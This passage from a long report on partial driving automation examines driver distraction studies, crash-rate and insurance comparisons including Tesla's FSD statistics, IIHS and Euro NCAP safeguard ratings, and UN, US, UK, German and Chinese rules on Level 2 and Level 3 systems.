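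Phone use appears to more than double when drivers use the automation, although the automation has no effect on it. Reagan and colleagues reduced the risk of this misleading comparison by analysing only motorway driving above 25 mph, though traffic on the same motorway can still be light or heavy. The Utah team reduced it by asking drivers to leave the automation off on randomly chosen days.

Comparing the same drivers over several weeks avoids some of this bias, but drivers' choices about when to use the system can also change. Groups A and B in the Volvo study together used Pilot Assist for about four hours in the first two weeks and 1.6 hours in the last two. Some had tried it cautiously and stopped using it. The later figures therefore depend more on people who liked the system, and part of the apparent increase in distraction could be a change in who was using it.

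The volunteers were not typical drivers. They were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation. The Super Cruise study excluded anyone with a police-reported crash in the previous year, so it may underestimate how badly some owners supervise.

### Is it sensible to pay less attention?

Drivers may look away because they correctly judge that the road needs less of their attention. On this view, a driver who checks a message on an empty motorway while the car holds its lane is using spare attention reasonably, and will look up again when traffic gets heavier.

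Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Their participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both automatic steering and speed control active. They did things other than driving about as often with the automation as without it, and looked away from the road for similar amounts of time. When an alert prompted them to take the wheel while their hands were off it, they reacted in 0.94 seconds on average. Some responded late or not at all, but the video showed them deliberately testing the system, often while explaining it to a passenger. They did this in clear weather and free-flowing traffic, with their eyes on the road.

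These results may conflict less with the Volvo study than they seem to. The most common "non-driving tasks" were talking to a passenger and checking the instrument panel, so a rise in phone use could go unnoticed among them. The researchers also checked whether any such task occurred within a 15-second window, so a quick glance at the dashboard counted as much as a long text message. But this study had far more drivers than any of the IIHS and MIT studies, and its eyes-off-road results do not depend on what counts as a task. Increased inattention is clearly not inevitable for every driver and every system. However, InsideEVs describes a study of 290 Autopilot disengagements by drivers, which found that they glanced away from the road more often while Autopilot was on.

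A computer model offers another way to judge whether drivers' glances away from the road are sensible. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares the length of drivers' glances into the car with those of a simulated driver who divides attention optimally. The real glances came from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which employees also used for commuting and leisure. The simulated glances were slightly longer than the real ones with lane centring on and slightly shorter with it off, so real drivers adjusted to the automation less than the simulated driver did. However, what counts as optimal depends on how heavily the modellers penalise looking away, and a model of normal traffic offers little evidence about a car that suddenly fails to brake.

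Silent failures, which the system does not signal, are the main weakness in the argument that drivers have attention to spare. Drivers can see traffic getting heavier, but they can't see that the sensors have missed an object in the lane. Drivers in group C of the Volvo study handled a phone or the car's controls for an average of 24 seconds at a time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 9 seconds in manual driving. They probably looked up during that time, but the object in the Gothenburg experiment came into view only about 11 seconds before drivers reached it.

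Looking away causes a crash only if it coincides with something that an attentive driver would have handled, and month-long studies are too small to measure how often that happens. Russell and colleagues recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, with no statistical link to whether the automation was on. Only one of the crashes involved both automatic steering and speed control. The driver, who was not distracted, tried to enter a bus lane, braked and bumped a toll gate at low speed.

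## Crash rates and insurance claims

Police reports and insurance claims cover far more driving than the month-long recordings, but they rarely show whether the automation was on, so researchers usually compare cars that have the system with cars that don't. These comparisons show no clear effect of partial automation on how often people crash. Tesla claims a large benefit for its newer system and knows when drivers had it on, but its comparison has other weaknesses.

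### Separating automation from emergency braking

Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking as well, so a simple comparison with other cars wrongly attributes the braking's safety benefit to the automation. In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS, Cicchino (2024) avoided this problem by comparing different versions of the same models. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino identified each car's equipment from its vehicle identification number and counted crashes in police reports from 17 US states.

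For crashes in which a Rogue hit the vehicle ahead, Cicchino compared Rogues with no crash avoidance system, those with emergency braking alone, those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and those with both plus Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist. For crashes in which a car left its lane, Cicchino compared cars with no system, cars with lane departure prevention (which steers briefly when the car is about to cross a line), and cars with lane departure prevention and partial automation.

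The analysis was a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than pure chance would make them. In outline, the model is:

**log(expected crashes) = log(miles driven) + effects of state, model year, driver's age and sex, and equipment**

Reversing the logarithm converts the equipment's effect into a rate ratio, the crash rate with the equipment divided by the rate without it. On motorways, Rogues with emergency braking alone had a rate ratio of 0.51 for rear-end crashes, meaning 49% fewer crashes per mile than Rogues with no system. Rogues that also had partial automation had a ratio of 0.38, or 62% fewer crashes. Most of that reduction was therefore associated with emergency braking. Dividing 0.38 by 0.51 gives about 0.74, so Rogues with both systems had about 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with emergency braking alone.

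Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the automation. ProPILOT's lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle. The table shows how much lower the crash rate was with partial automation than with the crash avoidance systems alone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Motorways | Roads limited to 35 mph or less |
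|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Rogue, lane departures | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The difference was larger on slow roads than on motorways, where it should be largest if the automation were preventing the crashes. Something else about these Rogues or their drivers probably explains much of it.

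Better headlights may partly explain why Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer lane departures on motorways. These cars were more likely to have them, and the difference was greatest in the dark, at 43%. But according to IIHS (2024), better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they cannot account for the whole difference. People who pay extra for automation may also drive differently.

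The slow-road check also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew the cars' total mileage but not which roads they were driven on. If ProPILOT owners drove a larger share of their miles on motorways, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per mile for that reason alone, and the motorway comparison would understate any benefit. But this would explain the whole 43% only if slow roads made up a 43% smaller share of ProPILOT owners' mileage than of other Rogue owners', which seems a large difference between people who bought the same car.

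### What insurers paid for

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's partner organisation, had studied the same models in 2021 using insurance claims. Its data come from insurers of 85% of US private passenger vehicles. Claims for damage to other people's property, which often follow a rear-end crash, were 8% less frequent for Rogues with emergency braking. Neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced these claims further.

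Among BMWs and Minis, these claims were 13% less frequent for cars with emergency braking and 25% less frequent for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring, which completes BMW's partial automation, brought no further reduction.

The extra benefit that seems to come from BMW's adaptive cruise control may come from better automatic emergency braking instead. Cicchino found that in BMWs without adaptive cruise control, emergency braking relied on radar alone and on some models worked only up to 35 mph. In those with adaptive cruise control, it also used a camera and worked at all speeds. Cicchino therefore did not analyse rear-end crashes for BMW.

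Claims data are an imprecise way to answer this question because they include even minor scrapes in car parks. Interstates carried 26% of US mileage in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, and rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of police-reported crashes. Even if a system designed for motorways prevented all of those, the other 94% would still happen.

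### A system that is usually off

Emergency braking is on by default, while drivers have to turn on partial automation themselves. In one field trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the software version. Individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. General Motors' data showed that drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. In nearly half of the remaining cars, it was on for less than a tenth of the distance driven on roads where it was available.

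Low use makes it hard to detect either a benefit or a harm. Suppose drivers use a system for 15% of their motorway miles. The car's overall motorway crash rate falls by 7.5% if the system halves the risk of a crash while it is on, and rises by 15% if it doubles the risk. The Rogues with ProPILOT had 73 rear-end crashes on motorways, and chance alone could easily have moved that number by 17, or 23%, in either direction. Cicchino's results therefore do not show that partial automation is harmless.

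The same reasoning casts further doubt on the 26% reduction. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for no more than 20% of their motorway miles, even a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on could have reduced the total by only about 20%. Nobody recorded how much they used it, so this makes the 26% figure less plausible but doesn't refute it.

These were early systems, and newer ones may do better. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, counting only rear-end crashes and lane departures on motorways, and reported no meaningful difference in risk. Unlike that study, a related one by LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) recorded when the system was on, and hard braking was less common with Super Cruise than in manual driving under similar conditions. This is encouraging, but hard braking is only a proxy for crashes, and it is also absent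 when a supervisor fails to react to a hazard.

### Tesla's case for a benefit

Tesla has an advantage over researchers who rely on police reports because the cars in its very large fleet record whether FSD (Supervised) was on and report serious collisions automatically. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's safety page compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek.

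Comparing FSD with the average driver produces the largest number, but comparing Teslas with each other is more informative. For each type of road, Tesla uses 2025 data from North America to compare cars using FSD with Teslas driven manually with emergency braking and other active safety features.

| | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per mile with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
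| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 40% to 69% lower |
| Main roads | 11% | 10% | 69% lower |
| Urban through roads | 22% | 33% | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 40% lower |

Minor collisions were also 48% to 59% less frequent with FSD. In Europe, between April and July 2026, Tesla recorded no motorway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with FSD and 88 in 429.3 million kilometres of manual driving (EVwire, 2026). At the manual rate, the expected number of collisions over the FSD distance is 8.6, and the chance of having none is about one in 5,000. By September the European data covered 102 million kilometres on all roads, and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD.

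With this much driving, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups of miles may not have been equally dangerous to begin with.

### Motorway miles and easy miles

A hypothetical system that has 20% more crashes per mile than a human driver on every type of road can still look safe if people mostly use it where crashes are rare.

| | Human driver | System |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles on motorways | 1.0 | 1.2 |
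| Crashes per million miles on other roads | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 3.1 | 1.56 |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

**human: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.1**

**system: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.56**

The more dangerous system has half as many crashes per mile, because it does 90% of its driving on motorways.

This problem affects Tesla's older claims for Autopilot, which drivers used mainly on motorways. For the third quarter of 2025, Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one every 993,000 miles without it. In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2024), Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving and found the two rates closer than Tesla had reported.

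Road type matters much less for FSD. In Tesla's figures, major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile off the motorway as on it. Given the shares of motorway driving in Tesla's table, this alone would make FSD's overall rate about 16% lower than the manual rate. In November 2025, Tesla reported one major collision every 5.1 million miles with FSD and one every 2.3 million in manual driving, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*, so the rate with FSD was 55% lower. Tesla now separates the results by road type, which removes most of the distortion it causes.

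Miles on the same type of road can still differ in difficulty. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and describes its results as associations rather than causal estimates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mile in hard conditions is five times as risky as an easy one. If 40% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles are hard, FSD will appear to have 46% fewer crashes without preventing any. If drivers never used FSD in hard conditions, the apparent reduction would be 62%. Choosing easy miles could therefore explain a good part of Tesla's result, but the 69% reduction on main roads would require a bigger difference in risk between hard and easy miles, or some other contributing factor.

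Drivers do seem to choose in this way, as the recordings around Washington showed, but sometimes the car hands back control on its own. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for a person. The human then has to drive the dangerous miles, so the miles driven by FSD are easier.

### Different crashes, cars and drivers

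Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But if a driver takes over seven seconds before impact and loses control, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Drivers can still be steering unsteadily half a minute after taking over, so a longer window would catch more of these crashes, but it would also include some unrelated to the automation.

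The comparison with the average US driver has a more basic problem, because its two figures cover different crashes. Tesla's major collisions are mostly those that trigger an airbag or a similar device. For the national figure, Tesla uses a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and divides the miles that all US vehicles drive by the number of vehicles in those crashes. Many cars need towing even when no airbag goes off. The national count also includes every vehicle in these crashes, even those that were driven away.

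Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found the mismatch inflates Tesla's advantage about threefold. If so, the average driver has a comparable crash about every 2 million miles rather than every 660,000, and FSD's apparent eightfold advantage falls to less than threefold. Tesla points out that the national figure omits many crashes that are never reported to police, which could understate Tesla's advantage.

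The cars also differ in age. US cars are more than 12 years old on average and often lack emergency braking. Carrier Management (2026), which reprinted the Reuters investigation, quotes Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University: "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car." Tesla executives have nevertheless described FSD as ten times safer than human drivers.

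Koopman uses the motorway figures from November 2025 to show how much the result depends on the choice of comparison. Teslas using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times as far as the average US vehicle but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The manually driven Teslas may also have been less modern, because Tesla's 2025 analysis includes FSD only on cars with its recent Hardware 4 computer and cameras but sets no such limit for manually driven cars.

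Owners who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla drivers, and may live where the roads are better. Comparing the same drivers with and without the system would control for many of these differences. Koopman also notes that Tesla publishes no separate figure for deaths, and that a very violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from the data.

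Koopman's conclusion that nothing useful follows from Tesla's report was fair for the comparison with the average driver, but it is too strong for the newer data by road type. A reduction of 40% or more on every type of road, with the same sensors recording crashes on both sides of the comparison, is some evidence of a benefit. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, and it comes from a company with a financial interest in the result. A more convincing study would use the cars' own records to match trips by driver, weather, traffic and hour, or ask owners to leave the system off on randomly chosen days, as the Utah researchers did.

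Any benefit would also come from the driver and the software together. FSD's crash total doesn't include collisions that the driver prevents, so a low crash rate is weak evidence of how safely the car would drive with nobody watching.

General Motors has claimed 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise without a crash that was the user's fault. This figure excludes crashes blamed on someone else, and it isn't compared with a figure for manual driving.

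### Why reported crashes are not a crash rate

The US government collects crash reports for many makes of car. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. Manufacturers must report within five days of learning of the crash. A crash in which a car only needs towing must be reported at Level 3 and above, but not at Level 2.

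The main weakness of the crash data is that manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. Some cars transmit the details almost immediately. Others record little, and their makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the automation was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that the reports do not represent all crashes for this reason. A company may report more crashes only because its cars record and transmit more data.

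Companies also do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, the raw crash counts cannot be converted into rates and can be misleading.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the automation on | 1 billion | 250 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 50 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 95% | 20% |
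| Crashes reported | 95 | 10 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Manufacturer A reports more than nine times as many crashes as Manufacturer B, but its cars crash half as often per mile. Dividing reported crashes by mileage would not fully correct the comparison, since A would still appear to have more than twice B's crash rate.

Several companies may report the same crash, and NHTSA cannot always match the duplicates. Under the 30-second rule, the data include crashes that happened well after the driver had taken over. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Koopman says Tesla withholds more than any other company, which prevents outsiders from checking its safety figures against its reports.

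NHTSA set up the order to find possible defects rather than to measure risk. The gaps matter less for that purpose, because investigators don't need a crash rate to notice that the same system keeps hitting the same kind of object.

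## Safeguard ratings and regulations

Drivers who supervise a car can stop paying attention without noticing, so manufacturers fit safeguards that monitor drivers and respond when they seem inattentive. Two consumer testing bodies now rate these safeguards, and regulators in many countries require some of them. Nobody has yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

### How the safeguards work

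A gaze monitor is a camera facing the driver, with LEDs so that it works in the dark. Simpler monitors track only the direction of the head, so they miss a driver who faces forward but looks down at a phone. Better ones also track the eyes. To check that the driver's hands are on the steering wheel, most cars measure force on the wheel, and some have a rim that senses touch. A weight hung on the wheel can imitate the force of a hand.

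None of this shows whether the driver has understood the traffic, and failing to understand it was the problem for most of the Gothenburg drivers who crashed. A "contextual" monitor might do better, because it also measures heart rate, how the car is moving and whether the driver has glanced at a hazard. According to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026), NHTSA plans to compare one with a conventional monitor in a simulator. Each of the 48 participants would take four ten-minute drives, which are short for studying attention.

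When a monitor detects a problem, the car may first show a message, then add a sound, and then vibrate the seat or pulse the brakes, since a driver absorbed in a screen can miss a message but will probably feel a jolt. Drivers adapt to the timing of the alerts, as the Tesla recordings showed, so the delay before the first alert becomes roughly the time they allow themselves to look away. A lockout like Tesla's penalizes drivers who ignore the alerts.

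Other safeguards work before the driver's attention lapses. Cooperative steering lets the driver move the car within the lane without switching off the lane centring. Limits on operating conditions, often enforced with a digital map, keep the automation off roads it cannot handle. If everything else fails, the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### The first IIHS ratings

IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In the test procedure, set out in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a test driver deliberately misbehaves by covering the camera with foil, draping cheesecloth over a baseball cap to hide their face, hanging an ankle weight on the steering wheel, and holding a foam block the size of a phone. Engineers repeat most tests three times and count only the worst result.

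They then give penalty points in seven categories.

| Category | Requirements for a good rating | Most penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects lowered eyes, a lowered head and hands off the wheel | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 s; a third kind or a slowdown within 20 s | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | Slowdown within 35 s, a call for help, and a lockout | 30 |
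| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms them | 5 |
| Resuming after a stop | Only if the driver is looking ahead and the stop was short | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | 10 |
| Safety features | Works only with seat belt fastened and emergency braking and lane departure systems on | 50 |

A total below 10 is good, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and anything higher is poor. Readers can calculate the totals from the grades IIHS publishes for each category. The table below separates the first three categories, which directly concern inattention, from the other four.

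| System | Inattention | Other categories | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 20 | 1 | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 35 | 10 | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 16 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 20 | 53 | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 40 | 70 | 110 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 90 | 53 | 143 | Poor |

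The overall rating is therefore a poor guide to how well a system deals with inattention. BlueCruise did as well as Lexus Teammate in those three categories, and got its poor rating mainly because of the 50 points for safety features. Nissan's hands-free system missed a marginal rating by one point. A good monitoring score on these tests also doesn't rule out problems on the road. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring grade, yet the NTSB found faults in BlueCruise's monitoring after two fatal crashes in 2024.

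The systems differed widely. When the test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16 (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Seven systems gave no combined alert within 15 seconds, and three never took emergency action. The Tesla software predated a December 2023 recall, so the results may not apply to later versions.

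Some of the limits are lenient given the hazards in earlier experiments. A car can get full marks for reminders even if it waits ten seconds before its first alert, nearly as long as the Gothenburg drivers had between first seeing the object and reaching it. If the slowdown begins after 35 seconds, a car at 70 mph will have travelled more than a kilometre with nobody in charge.

IIHS expected rapid improvement but has published no later results. Its ratings page, *Partial automation safeguards*, still listed only the original 14 systems in January 2026, and Kidd (2026), a presentation from that June, still cited the one acceptable system. The page adds a requirement that the automation not work above 80 mph. IIHS (2025) also plans to include driver attention systems in the criteria for its Top Safety Pick+ award, which would give manufacturers a stronger commercial reason to improve them.

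### Steering with the automation

Manufacturers disagree about what should happen when the driver turns the wheel slightly, perhaps to give a lorry more room. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep centring the car in its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stopped centring it when IIHS tested them. The Tesla driver had to switch the automatic steering back on, while Super Cruise could resume by itself once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

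The argument for switching off steering assistance is that it avoids mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about what the automation is doing. A driver who believes the assistance is off may be startled when the wheel moves. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, asked 1,260 owners of these four makes what their systems did. Most owners in every group thought the steering assistance stayed on. In Teslas and GM cars it switches off, so switching it off hadn't made its status clear to most of those owners.

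The owners then watched videos from the driver's seat of a car like their own. In one, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel (95% confidence interval 22% to 67%), and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side (12% to 46%). On an empty road, the two groups barely differed in what they said they would do with their hands.

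The 48% is a large relative difference but a small absolute one, because few people in any group would have kept their hands off.

| Would have no hands on the wheel beside the weaving trailer | Cooperative steering | Steering that switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free systems | Ford, 7% | GM, 11% |
| Hands-on systems | Nissan, 3% | Tesla, 9% |

The difference runs in the same direction for both kinds of system, so it is less likely to be an effect of hands-free driving. But Nissan and Tesla buyers may differ in other ways, and all of them were predicting their own behaviour while watching a video. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) suggests that drivers are reluctant to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system. This is plausible even for owners who think their system stays on, since drivers can form habits without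 understanding how the system works.

The survey also found that many owners misunderstood when they could take their hands off the wheel. About 45% of Tesla owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or more, although Autopilot required hands on the wheel. GM's system was hands-free, but 59% of GM owners thought it was not designed for extended hands-free use.

Cooperative steering is of limited practical use on a straight motorway, where the driver has little to steer around. A system can also technically stay on while resisting the driver so strongly that people complain of fighting it. Mueller and colleagues could not study that resistance, and manufacturers do not yet know how much of it drivers will accept as shared steering.

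### What Euro NCAP measures

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) also grades partial automation, but it gives systems credit for driving well. Its Assisted Driving grade combines "Assistance Competence" and "Safety Backup". The first covers driver engagement (including clear advertising, hands-on monitoring and cooperative steering) and how well the system controls speed and steering. The second covers collision avoidance and how the car responds to failed sensors or an unresponsive driver.

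In the 2025 results, the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X received the top grade, "Very Good". The Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS received "Moderate", according to Automotive World's *Euro NCAP*. The IIHS safeguard ratings do not measure how well a car keeps its lane or follows traffic. If Endsley's automation conundrum is right, more competent assistance could weaken the driver's attention, but it would also leave fewer mistakes to catch. Euro NCAP responds by requiring both driver engagement and competent assistance, and its *Assisted Driving* protocol includes a "balance principle".

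Driver monitoring also counts towards the ordinary star rating under Euro NCAP's 2026 rules. For top scores, cars must continuously track the driver's eyes and head and adjust their other safety systems in response, according to The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP unveils major 2026 safety testing protocols*. For instance, a collision warning could come earlier when the driver is looking away.

The first two cars tested both received five stars, but their driver monitoring differed. The ecomento article *BMW iX3 und Zeekr 7GT holen 5 Sterne in neuen Euro-NCAP-Tests* (2026) reports that the Zeekr earned full marks for detecting sudden visual distraction, while the BMW detected tiredness well but was less sensitive to short distractions. The stars also depend on protection in a crash and help afterwards, so buyers have to check the detailed results to learn about monitoring. The best score in November's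 round for "safe driving", the category that includes monitoring, was 74%, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

### Do better safeguards prevent crashes?

There is no direct evidence that systems with higher safeguard ratings crash less often, because no published study compares crash rates across ratings. Researchers struggle to find any effect of partial automation on crashes, so detecting a difference between two versions of it would need far more data.

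The indirect evidence is mixed. Stricter reminders helped in the experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, but the Volvo drivers with the most insistent reminders were the most distracted. A manufacturer that strengthens its monitoring with a software update creates a natural experiment, because the same cars and largely the same owners are on the road before and after. Tesla's December 2023 recall was such a case, but outsiders lack the mileage data to analyze it.

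The claim behind the ratings has also become less clear. In 2024, IIHS's president, David Harkey, saw "little evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer. In July 2026, he told WTOP News that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he repeated his worry about distraction (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). He did not cite a new study, and the crash-rate comparisons are still consistent with either statement.

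### Rules for systems that need watching

Many countries, including the UK and those of the European Union, approve cars under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. The rules also provide for locking out drivers who repeatedly fail to engage, and forbid manufacturers from describing the system misleadingly. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself, both on motorways.

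The United States has no equivalent. At a hearing in March 2026, the vice chair of the NTSB said these systems can vary greatly between manufacturers because there are no clear government standards, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*. NHTSA instead relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after cars are on sale. In 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require technology that prevents impaired driving, but the agency had not issued the standard by June 2026.

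After a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car in March 2025, China's industry ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. Later that year, it published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, intended to apply from 2027.

### What the car must do when nobody responds

At Level 3, UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for the takeover request, which it calls a transition demand. While the system is driving, the car must check that the driver is belted in and available, looking for signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. A driver may watch a film but not sleep. If the car finds no sign that the driver is available, it warns them and then issues a transition demand.

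The demand must escalate within four seconds. The system keeps driving throughout, and normally may not begin its minimal risk manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the demand began. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows down, usually at no more than 4 m/s². The distances at the top permitted speed of 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) are:

**during the ten seconds: 36.1 × 10 = 361 m**

**while stopping: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 m**

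The car must issue the takeover demand at least 524 metres before an exit or another planned event so that it can stop in time if the driver does nothing. It may have much less room before a sudden obstacle, and the regulation requires it to brake or steer to avoid an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, although some drivers need longer to judge the speed of nearby cars.

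The car must also record when the system was on, when it issued a takeover demand and when the driver took over. Without this record, a court might be unable to tell reliably whether the driver or the system was in control when a crash happened a second or two after a takeover.

### Who answers for a crash

The UN regulations govern the car's design and construction and leave legal responsibility to national law. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for the driving before, during and after any alert. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in 2024 involving a Ford with BlueCruise switched on, prosecutors charged the Ford's driver with homicide while driving under the influence. The manufacturer can share civil liability if its design contributed to a crash. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been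 reaching for a dropped phone.

Responsibility at Level 3 varies more.

| Who answers for the driving | Before a request | During the time budget | After it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, authorised system | The company behind the system | The company | The person in the driver's seat |
| Germany | The driver, if they ignore obvious trouble | The driver, if they delay taking over | The driver |
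| China, Level 3 pilot | The organisation operating the car | The organisation operating the car | The organisation operating the car |
| United States | Depends on the state and the court | Depends on the state and the court | Depends on the state and the court |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between driver and company most clearly. A system qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends when the user takes over or the time budget for doing so runs out. The user remains responsible throughout for things like insurance and seat belts. The company behind the system faces regulatory penalties if the system breaks traffic rules. The car's insurer compensates victims first and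 can then seek to recover the money from the company. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no driver can rely on this immunity yet.

German law leaves the person in the driver's seat more legally exposed. They may turn away from the road but must take over without delay when asked, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving. The UN regulation requires the car to allow at least ten seconds for this, but a driver in Germany may not use that time to finish something else first. The car's owner is liable to victims in any case, and insurance normally covers the claim.

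In China's pilot scheme, the organisation that operates the car pays for the car's share of the damage and can then recover money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. This is simple for victims, but the operators are companies, so the scheme does not settle how liability would work for a private owner.

These rules help explain why companies often prefer to improve a Level 2 system. At Level 2, a company can automate nearly everything and still leave the driver responsible. At Level 3, the company takes on much of the responsibility for the driving and must also guarantee a warning.

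### What became of Level 3

Honda released the first approved Level 3 car in 2021, leasing 100 in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which reached the United States in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot in January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The revised S-Class went on sale without it, and EVMagz expected the same for the EQS.

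In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only at up to 60 km/h and on certain roads in California and Nevada. In Germany, Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h, still slower than much motorway traffic. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. None of these reasons concerns drivers who failed to take over, and few people drove the cars, so the pause is not evidence that Level 3 was either dangerous or safe.

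The restrictions that made Drive Pilot manageable also removed much of its value, as happened with truck platooning. Mercedes replaced it in the US with a supervised system that works in more places. The company still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto, and is testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi. General Motors has announced an eyes-off system for 2028. In December 2025, China permitted two Level 3 models on designated roads, one in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. These conditions are also narrow, so China has yet to show that Level 3 can be sold profitably, something Mercedes could not do.

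### Should companies skip the supervised stages?

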